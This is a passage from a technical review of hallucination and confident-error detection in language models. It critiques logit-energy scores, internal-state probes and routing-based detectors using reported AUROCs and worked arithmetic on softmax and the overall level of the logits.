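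Semantic entropy is the only rival method in these tests. The paper does not report the mean log-probability of the same answers, which also varies between questions when all the answers agree. It therefore shows that token scores contain information that semantic entropy misses, but not that this information comes from log Z. It could plausibly come from log-probability instead. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a set of medical questions, an answer's log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.622, clearly better than chance (0.5), compared with 0.702 for semantic entropy.

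Some of the gain on the full datasets may not come from token scores. Unlike semantic entropy, Semantic Energy favours answers from larger groups, as would a simple count of the samples that agree with the answer. The paper does test the opposite simplification, using the energy of one answer without grouping. This needs only a single pass but did worse on both datasets. Ma and colleagues also concede that cross-entropy training does not make logits strictly equivalent to energies.

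### Spilled Energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, instead compare the logits of two adjacent steps in one generation. Their starting point is the chain rule of probability. If a model answers a question with "Rome" and then a full stop, the two conditional probabilities are

p(Rome | question) = p(question, Rome) / p(question)

p(full stop | question, Rome) = p(question, Rome, full stop) / p(question, Rome)

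When we multiply them, p(question, Rome) cancels, since it is the numerator of the first fraction and the denominator of the second. Softmax also computes each conditional probability as a fraction, with the chosen token's exponentiated logit above and Z below. Minut and colleagues match the two kinds of fraction part by part. The exponentiated logit of "Rome" at the first step and Z at the second then both represent p(question, Rome), so the logit of "Rome" should equal the next step's log Z. The difference between them is the spilled energy:

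ΔE = log Z at the next step − logit of the chosen token

Their second score, the marginalised energy, is −log Z at a single step, which is the same as the free energy. The example below uses invented logits to calculate both scores.

| Step | Candidates and logits | Chosen token | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome 12, Milan 9, the 8 | Rome | 12.07 |
| 2 | full stop 13, comma 11, and 10 | full stop | 13.17 |

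The spilled energy for "Rome" is 13.17 − 12 = 1.17, and the marginalised energy at the second step is −13.17. On this account, a spilled energy of zero means the two steps are consistent, and a large value suggests an error.

The chain rule fixes only the value of each fraction, so it does not require the two quantities to match. Multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number leaves its value unchanged. For example, adding 5 to every logit at step 2 would raise the spilled energy from 1.17 to 6.17 without changing any probability. A model with perfect probabilities could therefore have any amount of spilled energy.

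A model with no spilled energy would also behave oddly, because its log Z would have to fall at each step by the surprise of the token just chosen. After 500 tokens with an average surprise of 1, log Z would be 500 lower than at the start. Minut and colleagues accept that nothing in the architecture or the training loss makes the two quantities equal. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) had already used this freedom in softmax to define an energy, but it then trained the model on that energy.

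Spilled energy could still detect errors without this justification. Replacing the logit with log p + log Z gives

ΔE = −log p + (log Z at the next step − log Z at this step)

For "Rome" this is 0.07 + 1.10 = 1.17. Spilled energy is the token's ordinary surprise plus the change in log Z, and the surprise alone may explain much of the score's success.

### Nine benchmarks and a missing baseline

The first experiment used sums of 13-digit numbers, with wrong answers made by adding a random error to the right one. Spilled energy separated right from wrong answers better than the raw logit did, especially when the error was between 1 and 10. However, the models had not produced these wrong answers themselves, so the test shows that the score can detect text the model would probably not have written. This is easier than detecting the model's own mistakes.

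The main tests used answers that the models generated on nine benchmarks. Three are mostly factual (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about films), and a fourth is HotpotQA with supporting text. The others cover mathematics, film-review sentiment (IMDB), inference between sentences (MNLI) and two kinds of pronoun puzzle (Winobias and Winogrande). The table gives the average AUROC over all nine for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. When an answer had several tokens, the evaluation used the lowest or highest token value.

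| Score | Llama base | Llama tuned | Mistral base | Mistral tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.549 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.559 |
| Probes, averaged over training datasets | 0.628 | 0.642 | 0.621 | 0.656 |
| Raw logit, highest | 0.569 | 0.546 | 0.495 | 0.634 |
| Marginalised energy, lowest | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.711 |
| Spilled energy, lowest | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.775 |

Spilled energy scores highest for three of the four models in this table. The probes are small classifiers trained on hidden states, and their row mostly measures how well they transfer to datasets they were not trained on. When tested on their own training dataset, the probes for the tuned Llama averaged 0.864, well above spilled energy's 0.732. Spilled energy needs no training, so the comparison across datasets is reasonable for a detector that has to handle unpredictable questions.

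The averages hide large differences between tasks. Spilled energy scored between 0.79 and 0.92 on TriviaQA, but it was close to guessing on Winogrande (0.48 to 0.55) and IMDB (0.43 to 0.60). On MNLI it reached 0.9997 with the base Llama, which is suspiciously high for such a task. MNLI has only three possible labels, and the score may reflect which label the model chose.

On IMDB, the AUROCs for the lowest and highest values of the same score always add up to 1. For marginalised energy on the tuned Llama, for example, they are 0.144 and 0.856. This would happen if each answer were a single token, making the lowest and highest values identical, and the evaluation treated a low value as a sign of error in one case and of correctness in the other. Switching from the lowest to the highest value would then only reverse the direction of the score. A detector in use needs a direction fixed in advance,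 but no single direction works for both IMDB and HotpotQA with supporting text, where the version that scored 0.144 on IMDB scored 0.976.

This also affects the baseline. The main comparison uses the highest raw logit, but in the appendix the lowest raw logit averages 0.726 on the base Llama, which beats spilled energy's 0.687. The definition of spilled energy is also confusing because it equates the difference given above with its own negative. Minut and colleagues use the negative form in their conference slides but still associate large values with hallucination. The sign determines whether the answer token with the lowest value has the least spilled energy or the most.

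None of these tests includes log-probability. The raw logit cannot replace it, because the two differ by log Z, the quantity in question. Spilled energy contains the token's surprise, so it could beat the raw logit just by restoring the normalisation that the raw logit lacks. Only a comparison with the log-probability of the same answer tokens could show whether the change in log Z helps.

Spilled energy also depends heavily on finding the tokens that contain the answer. For open questions, a separate Mistral model extracts a short answer from the full response, with up to five retries. With the tuned Mistral, this worked for 87 to 94 per cent of responses, and the evaluation dropped the rest. Scoring only the answer tokens improved the AUROC of spilled energy by 24 per cent, to an average of 0.733, but improved that of the raw logit by only 9 per cent. If the 24 per cent means percentage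 points, spilled energy over the whole response had an AUROC of about 0.49, which is no better than guessing. If it is a relative gain, the AUROC was about 0.59.

Minut and colleagues found that false alarms outside the answer tokens occurred mostly at punctuation marks and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are acceptable. Low probability is also misleading there, and spilled energy includes the token's full surprise.

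## The case for looking past the output layer

Log-probability, LogTokU and the energy scores all use the logits from a model's last layer, so they cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a right one when both produce the same logits. Such cases are the main reason to look further back in the network, at the hidden states and the updates that form them.

### How often models are confidently wrong

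A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model gives high probability. The number of confident errors depends on the cut-off for high probability, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) set at a mean token probability of 0.95 in *The Alignment Paradox*. They tested five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each. Every model answered about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA with greedy decoding. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's counts, show how often an answer above the cut-off was wrong.

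| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Wrong when confident, base | Wrong when confident, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.5% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions. The chat format explains part of the increase, but without it three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the tuned Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main test and 924 in the test of prompt formats.

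A mean token probability of 0.95 also overstates confidence in the whole answer, since five tokens averaging 0.95 give a probability of 0.95⁵, or 0.77. Tuned models often answer in full sentences, whose predictable words raise the mean further. Confident errors made up only 5 to 16 per cent of the tuned models' mistakes, so most mistakes had a lower probability.

Sampling more answers does not reliably catch the rest. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and in 68.4 per cent of cases the tuned models repeated the same false name. Semantic Energy's modest results on unanimous answers are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC dropped from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the 0.72 to 0.87 that Gabriel and Wang measured for semantic agreement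 on the same two datasets, unless it covers only confident answers.

Other measurements suggest that how much right and wrong answers overlap in confidence depends on the model and the task. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the average log-probability of right and wrong answers differed by only about 0.05. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) found relatively few high-confidence errors in two 70-billion-parameter models, but those errors clustered in the hardest constructions.

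### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models sometimes give confident wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then put each question in a new setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model answered wrongly. Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, 10 to 40 per cent of these wrong answers had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

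For Llama on TriviaQA, these confident errors overlapped between two different settings by 27 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random selections of wrong answers, so they were not random. But one of the settings is about Bob, the weaker of two students, who only needs to pass a test and is told that guessing is better than leaving a blank. A model that answers wrongly in that setting may reasonably be predicting what such a student would write.

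A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), offers some evidence that the correct answer is still available inside the network. The researchers adjusted the hidden states in a direction meant to favour correct answers. This removed up to 22 per cent of errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, but less than 8 per cent of errors on questions it could not. If the hidden states contain knowledge that does not reach the output, a detector might find it there. The practical gain was small, though, as classifiers trained for confident errors of this kind beat general methods by 1 to 5 per cent.

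### A passage that misleads

A false passage in the prompt can also produce confident errors, so adding one directly tests whether logits measure reliable evidence. Zhou, Medina and Chawla ran this test in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two datasets that come with supporting passages. They had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading passages that pointed to plausible wrong answers.

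Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one. Each model gave 15 sampled answers per question in each condition, and GPT-4.1 mini compared them with the reference answer. A question counted as mostly correct if more than 60 per cent of its answers were right, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40 per cent were.

The passages had a strong effect on accuracy. With a correct passage, the share of right answers was usually close to 1, and with a misleading one it was usually close to 0. Without a passage, that share varied more.

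Zhou and colleagues measured confidence by computing LogTokU's epistemic uncertainty (EU) for every token and averaging the ten lowest values in each answer. When a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly correct ones, EU fell, as it should. EU should have risen when a misleading passage turned mostly correct answers into mostly wrong ones, but its distribution narrowed for all three models. It also moved lower for Qwen and, most clearly, for Gemma, while Fanar's average changed only modestly.

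A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, had a relatively stable EU on Natural Questions when the passage misled it. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as better calibration. A stable EU is better than a falling one, but it still gives no warning that the answers have become wrong.

This is not quite a test of LogTokU as a detector, because LogTokU scores an answer by its least reliable tokens, while this measure uses the ten most certain. The prompts with passages limited answers to 15 words, so those ten tokens could include routine words and phrases copied from the passage. Zhou and colleagues focused on this measure because it was the most informative of those they examined. They also used a different prompt when there was no passage, which could itself have shifted the logits. Still, the experiment shows that consistently wrong answers can have large logits.

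### Grounding and confidence

The models were prompted to answer only with facts from the supplied sources. A model that repeated a false passage was therefore following instructions, and its answer was grounded but wrong. Confidence cannot settle both whether an answer is grounded and whether it is correct.

| Year in the passage | Model's answer | Factually correct | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
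| 1913 | 1913 | yes | yes |
| 1931 | 1931 | no | yes |
| 1931 | 1913 | yes | no |
| 1913 | 1931 | no | no |

The model could give its answer a high probability and a large logit in any of these rows. The support for "1931" in the second row comes from the passage, and the support for "1913" in the third comes from training. The final logit combines both sources in one number. A system that answers from retrieved documents therefore needs to check whether the documents are true as well as whether the model is confident.

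Missing context can similarly make a model's confidence misleading. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a model answered questions that depended on a definition it had not received. Its confidence score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.66, but flagged errors well once the prompt included the definition.

Detectors that look inside the network can still miss errors that come from false passages. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* that these detectors, too, treat an error copied faithfully from a source as low in uncertainty. To catch it, a detector would need to find some trace of the source's unreliability, and the network may not have computed one.

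### Four places to observe uncertainty

Liang and colleagues give a more general argument for looking inside the model. They distinguish four points where one can observe its uncertainty and order them from most to least informative. The information at each point can be calculated from the information at the previous one, but not the reverse.

| Observation point | What a detector reads there | What the next step discards |
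|---|---|---|
| Component updates | what each attention head and feed-forward network adds | which component added what |
| Hidden state | the sum of those updates | the vector's overall length and the common level of the logits |
| Token probabilities | the model's prediction over its vocabulary | differences in wording |
| Meanings | the probability of each distinct answer | |

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward networks process each position separately. Suppose attention heads add 3 to the logit of "1931" and feed-forward networks add 1 in one case, and these amounts are swapped in another. Ignoring the rescaling before the output, the total is 4 in both cases. If attention supplied the passage's content and the feed-forward networks supplied learned facts, one could tell where the answer came from using the separate updates but not the logit alone.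 Liang and colleagues state the general rule that if two internal states give the same values closer to the output but differ in the property to be detected, no score computed from those values can distinguish them.

One classification scheme groups raw logits with probabilities because both describe the same prediction. Under that scheme, the dispute between log-probability and LogTokU is about how best to read a single observation point.

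The output matrix has many more rows than the hidden state has numbers, so the full list of logits normally determines the rescaled hidden state. This weakens the rule as an objection to the output layer. A detector loses far more information when it reduces tens of thousands of logits to a single entropy, or when a service returns only the top 20 log-probabilities. The argument therefore works well against simple output scores. Ruling out every possible output score would require showing that the earlier layers or separate updates contain something useful that the full set of logits lacks.

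### How much the inner layers add

Liang and colleagues measured the difference on one task, predicting whether an answer is correct. They trained small classifiers on four nested feature sets. The smallest described the meanings of the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers. The second added token probabilities from one pass over the greedy answer, the third added hidden states, and the fourth added component updates. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC on two datasets of short factual questions.

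| Features up to and including | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 tuned | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 base | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 tuned | PopQA, Qwen2.5 tuned | PopQA, Qwen2.5 base | PopQA, Llama 3.1 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.907 |
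| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.913 |

Hidden states improved the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.036 for the tuned Qwen, but by no more than 0.008 for the other two models. Component updates added at most 0.009 and once lowered the AUROC slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, no step changed the AUROC by more than 0.007. Every row includes information from the 20 samples, so the table does not show how hidden states would compare with token probabilities in a true single-pass test.

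The averages may understate the value of hidden states for detecting confident errors, which matter most. Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis for the tuned Qwen while progressively removing its less confident answers. All four feature sets became less effective, but the hidden states' advantage over token probabilities was largest among confident errors, which is the study's best support for looking past the output layer.

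Two other results favour the output layer. Mean token entropy never beat the classifier trained on the corresponding features, so entropy's weakness may come partly from its formula rather than from the layer where it is measured. Liang and colleagues also split the final hidden state into directions that strongly affect the logits and directions that barely affect them. The directions with little effect predicted correctness on their own, but adding them to the others improved prediction by almost nothing.

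Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for warning signs in earlier layers of Mistral-7B and found none. The logit lens applies the output matrix to an earlier hidden state as if it came from the last layer. Through roughly the first 85 per cent of the layers, the top two logits stayed within about 0.3 of each other. The gap then grew to more than 4 within three layers, in the same way for confident right and wrong answers. But the logit lens translates each state into a next-token prediction, so a classifier trained on the hidden states themselves could still detect differences that the lens misses.

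### How a probe works

The probes in the Spilled Energy comparison were classifiers of this kind. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If h = (2, 1), the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and b = −0.1, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0 and the probability of an error is 0.73.

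To train a probe, researchers run the language model on a set of questions, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer as right or wrong. They then adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The language model does not change, and scoring a new answer takes almost no extra computation.

The choice of token matters. Zhou and colleagues selected tokens using EU, which is computed from the logits, and gave the probe the average of those tokens' hidden states. Their best probe beat log-probability in every test. However, the tests used questions without passages, so the results do not show that a probe would catch the errors caused by misleading passages.

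Kossen and colleagues train a probe without needing the correct answers to the training questions. They sample ten answers to each question, compute the semantic entropy, and train the probe to predict from the model's hidden state whether that entropy is high or low. If the hidden state comes from the last token of the prompt, the probe can make its prediction before the model has written anything. These probes transferred better to new datasets than probes trained on correctness, though they did less well than sampling. Like semantic entropy, they also miss mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

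### Entropy at every layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) uses only three numbers from each layer. It applies the logit lens to the combined attention output, the feed-forward output and the hidden state, and records the entropy of each resulting distribution. A model with 28 layers gives 84 numbers, which a small neural network turns into a hallucination score. The idea is that the attention and feed-forward distributions should concentrate on the same token when an answer is well supported, but may stay spread out or concentrate on different tokens when it is not.

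They tested three instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets, with a separate detector for each combination. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four datasets.

| Detector | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.642 | 0.598 | 0.652 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.635 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.743 |
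| TriLens | 0.927 | 0.886 | 0.915 |

The separate attention and feed-forward readings seem to help. With a simple linear probe, the average AUROC rose from 0.814 with the hidden-state entropies alone to 0.878 with all three readings. Repeating the hidden-state entropies three times, to match the number of inputs, made no difference.

The comparison with perplexity and entropy is less informative, because TriLens was trained on labelled examples and those two scores were not. HALT showed how much training can extract from output probabilities alone, but TriLens was not compared with it. On TriviaQA, where the model has to rely on memory, the most informative single layer was also close to the output.

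In addition, the detector scored answers that the researchers fed through the model, so, as in the Spilled Energy arithmetic test, it may partly be detecting text that the model would not have written.

### Signals from expert routing

Many recent open models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. InnerExpert, the detector built by Fonseca and colleagues, measures how evenly the router spreads its choices, how much the chosen experts' outputs differ, and how many experts the answer has used so far. It combines these measurements with attention and hidden-state scores to give each token a probability of hallucination.

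The detector was trained on questions about the news from 2024 and 2025, with another language model marking the false parts of each answer. The tests covered news questions from the first half of 2026 and four other datasets. A version using decision trees reached an average AUROC of 0.912 for whole answers from Gemma-4-26B and 0.882 for those from the smaller OLMoE. For individual tokens, it reached 0.753 and 0.736, compared with 0.541 and 0.639 for output entropy.

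No single routing signal worked well on both models. The entropy of expert use had an answer-level AUROC of 0.884 on Gemma but 0.613 on OLMoE, and router entropy on Gemma was worse than guessing, at 0.327. A detector that uses these signals therefore has to relearn how each one relates to hallucination in each model. InnerExpert needs only one generation, but collecting and processing the signals makes that generation take about three times as long.

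The output baselines are stronger than they look. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.172 on OLMoE because wrong answers usually had lower perplexity than right ones. Reversing the score would give 0.828, not very far behind InnerExpert. On Gemma, perplexity worked in the usual direction, with an AUROC of 0.608. One would therefore need some labelled answers to know whether to reverse the score, but InnerExpert needs them too.

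Some of InnerExpert's inputs may also reveal a token's position. The attention score, for example, adds another negative number at each token, so it generally falls as the answer gets longer. By itself, it had a token-level AUROC of about 0.31 on both models. Reversing the score would give about 0.69, which is better than output entropy on either model. The baselines did not include token position, so it is unclear how much of InnerExpert's performance comes from the experts and how much from position.

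### Labels, access and transfer

Defenders of output scores can accept that hidden states contain extra information but still object that it is hard to use. Usually only the developer, or someone running an open model, has access to the hidden states needed to train a probe. The training labels may be expensive or wrong, and each new model needs a new probe.

Probes may also learn features of a dataset instead of general signs of error. The probes in the Spilled Energy study did much worse on datasets they were not trained on. TriLens transferred better, with an average AUROC of 0.848 when Yang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, compared with 0.678 for SAPLMA. All four datasets consist of short English question-answering tasks, so this result is only weak evidence of how well TriLens would work on summaries or long conversations.

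Even internal detectors that need no training can depend on shortcuts. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies image-captioning models that sometimes mention objects that are not in the image. It compares two output scores, five internal detectors and, as a very simple baseline, the position of the object's name in the caption. The figures are average AUROCs over six models and 5,000 images.

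| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.703 |
| Entropy | 0.719 |
| Five internal detectors | 0.732 to 0.813 |
| Word position | 0.797 |
| Word position divided by caption length | 0.805 |

A word's position helps predict hallucinations because models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and make more mistakes later. To find out whether the internal detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues removed the sentences before an object's name, or replaced them with uninformative text that left its position almost unchanged. For two detectors based on attention, position accounted for 93 and 98 per cent of the resulting fall in their scores. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the model in the main analysis, these two detectors also worked nearly as well when a blank grey image replaced the photograph, so they could hardly have been checking the caption against the photograph.

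Chen and colleagues then asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first. Hallucinated objects now appeared earlier in the captions, and both attention-based detectors fell to near chance. Three other internal detectors, which compare or decode hidden states, held up better, so the failure does not discredit internal signals in general. But a high AUROC on one kind of prompt is weak evidence that a detector has found a sign of error.

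The internal detectors beat output scores mainly on objects that the model would have named even without seeing the image. On errors that depended on the image, the two output scores, log-probability and entropy, did about as well. When Chen and colleagues added these two scores to a combination of word position and all five internal detectors, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.66 to 0.71. This measure gives more weight to finding rare errors and would be about 0.23 by chance.

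## Whether the overall level of the logits carries information

Detectors that use hidden states draw on information from earlier in the network, whereas LogTokU and the energy scores use only the final logits. They assume that the logits carry information about reliability that softmax removes. Softmax removes only one number per position, the common level of the logits, so the assumption holds only if that level varies with the reliability of the model's output.

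### What softmax removes

Suppose we add a constant c to every logit at one position. Since exp(zᵢ + c) = exp(c) × exp(zᵢ), every exponential grows by the same factor, and so does their sum:

exp(zᵢ + c) / (exp(z₁ + c) + exp(z₂ + c) + …) = exp(c) × exp(zᵢ) / (exp(c) × Z) = pᵢ

Adding c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels, but raises log Z by c. Entropy therefore stays the same while free energy falls by c. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) derives this contrast for graph neural networks.

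Ma and colleagues use the pair of logits in the first two rows below as an example. The third row shifts the same logits again so that their mean is zero, and the fourth shifts them so that log Z is zero. The vocabulary has only two tokens.

| Version | Logits | Probabilities | log Z | EU | Energy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (20, 18) | 0.88, 0.12 | 20.13 | 0.050 | −20 |
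| Raised by 10 | (30, 28) | 0.88, 0.12 | 30.13 | 0.033 | −30 |
| Mean of zero | (1, −1) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1.13 | 1.000 | −1 |
| log Z of zero | (−0.13, −2.13) | 0.88, 0.12 | 0 | −7.9 | 0.13 |

A model would generate the same text from any of these rows. LogTokU nevertheless rates the second row as better supported than the first, because it calculates EU as 1 / (1 + the mean of the largest logits).

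Converting logits to log-probabilities loses only their common level. The four words of the textbook example have a mean logit of 0.425 and a mean log-probability of −1.585. Subtracting the mean from each list gives the same four numbers: 0.775, 0.475, −0.325 and −0.925. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that this operation, called centring, is useful with commercial services, which typically return log-probabilities and not logits. The log-probabilities of every token are enough to recover the logits, except for their mean.

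It follows that log Z has two parts:

log Z = mean logit − mean log-probability

For the four words this is 0.425 + 1.585 = 2.01. Only the mean logit cannot be recovered from the probabilities. The mean log-probability covers the whole vocabulary, so it mostly reflects the tens of thousands of tokens that the model would almost never choose. Softmax preserves it, but it has little effect on entropy or the chosen token's log-probability.

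A raw-logit score can therefore beat log-probability even when the common level carries no information. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 at two positions, and the mean logit is 3 at both. If the mean log-probability over the vocabulary is −20 at the first position and −15 at the second, log Z is 23 and 18, and the chosen token's logit is 22.3 and 17.3. An energy score can distinguish the two positions, but so could a detector with the full list of log-probabilities. Ma and colleagues argue that normalisation discards evidence strength, but such a result would show only that the usual formulas ignore the unlikely tokens.

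### Why the training loss ignores the level

Cross-entropy, the standard next-token loss, gives each logit a gradient equal to the token's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If the first token is correct in the example, the gradients are 0.88 − 1 = −0.12 and 0.12 − 0 = 0.12. The gradients always sum to zero because the probabilities and the targets each sum to 1. This sum is the rate at which the loss changes when all the logits rise by the same amount, so the loss does not push their overall level up or down.

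Ma and colleagues accept that adding a constant leaves the probabilities alone, but warn that "intuition is not always trustworthy" and argue that gradient descent constrains the logits anyway. The two parts into which they split the loss, an evidential loss and a remainder, cancelled when both logits rose by 10, and they do so for any logits large enough for the split to be defined. Let K be the number of tokens, S the sum of (zⱼ + 1) over all of them, and z_y the logit of the correct token. When all the logits rise together, the parts change at these rates:

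- evidential loss: K/S − 1/(z_y + 1)
- remainder: 1/(z_y + 1) − K/S

For (20, 18) with the first token correct, the rates are 0.0024 and −0.0024. The argument works only for the evidential loss by itself, but the model trains on the sum of that loss and the remainder.

Even by itself, the evidential loss would be an odd constraint. If the second token were correct, the loss's rate would be −0.0026, and training would raise the level. The loss would therefore lower the level when the model's top token was right and raise it when that token was wrong, which is not how evidence should accumulate.

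Some of the confusion may come from the word "scale", which Ma and colleagues use for the size of the logits in general. Multiplying the logits changes the differences between them, while adding the same constant to each does not. For example, doubling (20, 18) to (40, 36) raises the first probability from 0.88 to 0.98 and cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. Cross-entropy does depend on the differences between logits, but those differences can be recovered exactly from the probabilities.

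The theorem that evidence accumulates during training has a similar problem, because it assumes each logit can be adjusted separately. If that were true, the mean logit would keep its starting value throughout training, since the gradient sums to zero across the logits. With the mean fixed, the log-probabilities would determine every logit, and softmax would lose no information. The overall level can carry information of its own only if the logits are linked through the network's shared weights.

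### How the level could still track familiarity

Those shared weights are the basis of the best defence of logit evidence. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, start from a simple identity. Each logit is the product of a token's output vector and the hidden state, so the mean logit is the product of the mean output vector, μ, and the hidden state, h:

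mean logit = μ · h

The level therefore depends on the direction of the hidden state, which differs between prompts. If training happened to turn the hidden states of familiar prompts towards μ, those prompts would have a higher level, even though the loss does not reward a higher level.

We can work out when a training step has this effect. Let wᵢ be the output vector of token i, and treat the hidden state as directly adjustable. One step then changes the mean logit in proportion to

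μ · w_y − (p₁ μ · w₁ + p₂ μ · w₂ + …)

where w_y is the correct token's vector. The level rises if the correct token's vector lies closer to the direction of μ than the average vector the model predicts. Suppose "Barack" and "George" each have a probability of 0.5, and their products with μ are 0.8 and 0.2. An example with "Barack" raises the level by 0.3 units, and one with "George" lowers it by 0.3. Once the probabilities match the frequencies in the data, the steps cancel on average, so thousands of further examples would not keep raising the level.

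Before that point, however, the level does change, and it changes in similar ways for similar prompts, so it could be linked to familiarity. Whether it rises or falls with familiarity would depend on which tokens have output vectors close to μ, and the loss gives no reason to expect those tokens to be the answers the model knows best.

With plain gradient descent, the updates to the output vectors sum to zero, as the logit gradients do, so the mean output vector μ would stay at its initial value unless the model also used the output vectors to represent its input tokens. Most language models are instead trained with the optimiser Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so the updates need not sum to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) shows that the squared gradient size is, on average, proportional to the token's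 frequency, so a token that is 100 times rarer typically has gradients a tenth as large.

Suppose three output vectors should move by 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1 in some direction, so that the updates sum to zero. Adam divides each update by that token's typical gradient size. If those sizes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05, the updates become 1.2, −1.0 and −2.0, which sum to −1.8. The rare third token's small correction becomes the largest, and the mean vector moves. The proposed fix, Coupled Adam, uses one shared estimate of gradient size for all tokens, so the updates sum to zero again. Because the common level largely disappears when the optimiser is changed, it is a doubtful measure of how much a model has learned.

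Ma and colleagues come close to conceding this in the Semantic Energy paper, where they write that logits resemble energies "only due to implicit constraints arising from network initialization and regularization during training".

At initialisation, the level is close to zero for every prompt. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose weights all start as random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Averaging over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens leaves each number in μ about 0.00006 from zero. With a normalised hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the initial mean logits would be within about 0.01 of zero.

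Weight decay, the most common form of regularisation, shrinks every weight by the same proportion. Neither constraint depends on which prompts are familiar, so they can limit how far the level drifts but do not explain why it should be higher where the model knows more.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues use free energy, which is −log Z, to measure a classifier's epistemic uncertainty because it is low for easy, familiar images and high for difficult or unfamiliar ones. These results show that log Z can track familiarity, but they don't show that the mean logit does, because free energy also depends on the mean log-probability. If a classifier scores one label far above the others, log Z will be high even when the mean logit is zero.

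### The level in a trained model

Measurements from a real model show that the level of the logits is only loosely related to the predictions. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two stages, first by ordinary fine-tuning and then on a blend of its own logits and those of an earlier checkpoint. The paper recorded logit statistics on 200 examples from the training data.

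| Statistic | Earlier checkpoint | After fine-tuning | After training on blended logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 3.65 | 2.87 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation of logits | 3.06 | 3.18 | 3.16 |
| Highest logit | 43.25 | 48.75 | 60.50 |
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Top probability | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In the second stage the mean logit fell by two thirds, while the standard deviation, entropy and top probability barely changed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which does not constrain the mean logit. Noise in training can make the mean drift like a random walk, and weight decay or other details of the optimiser can push it in one direction.

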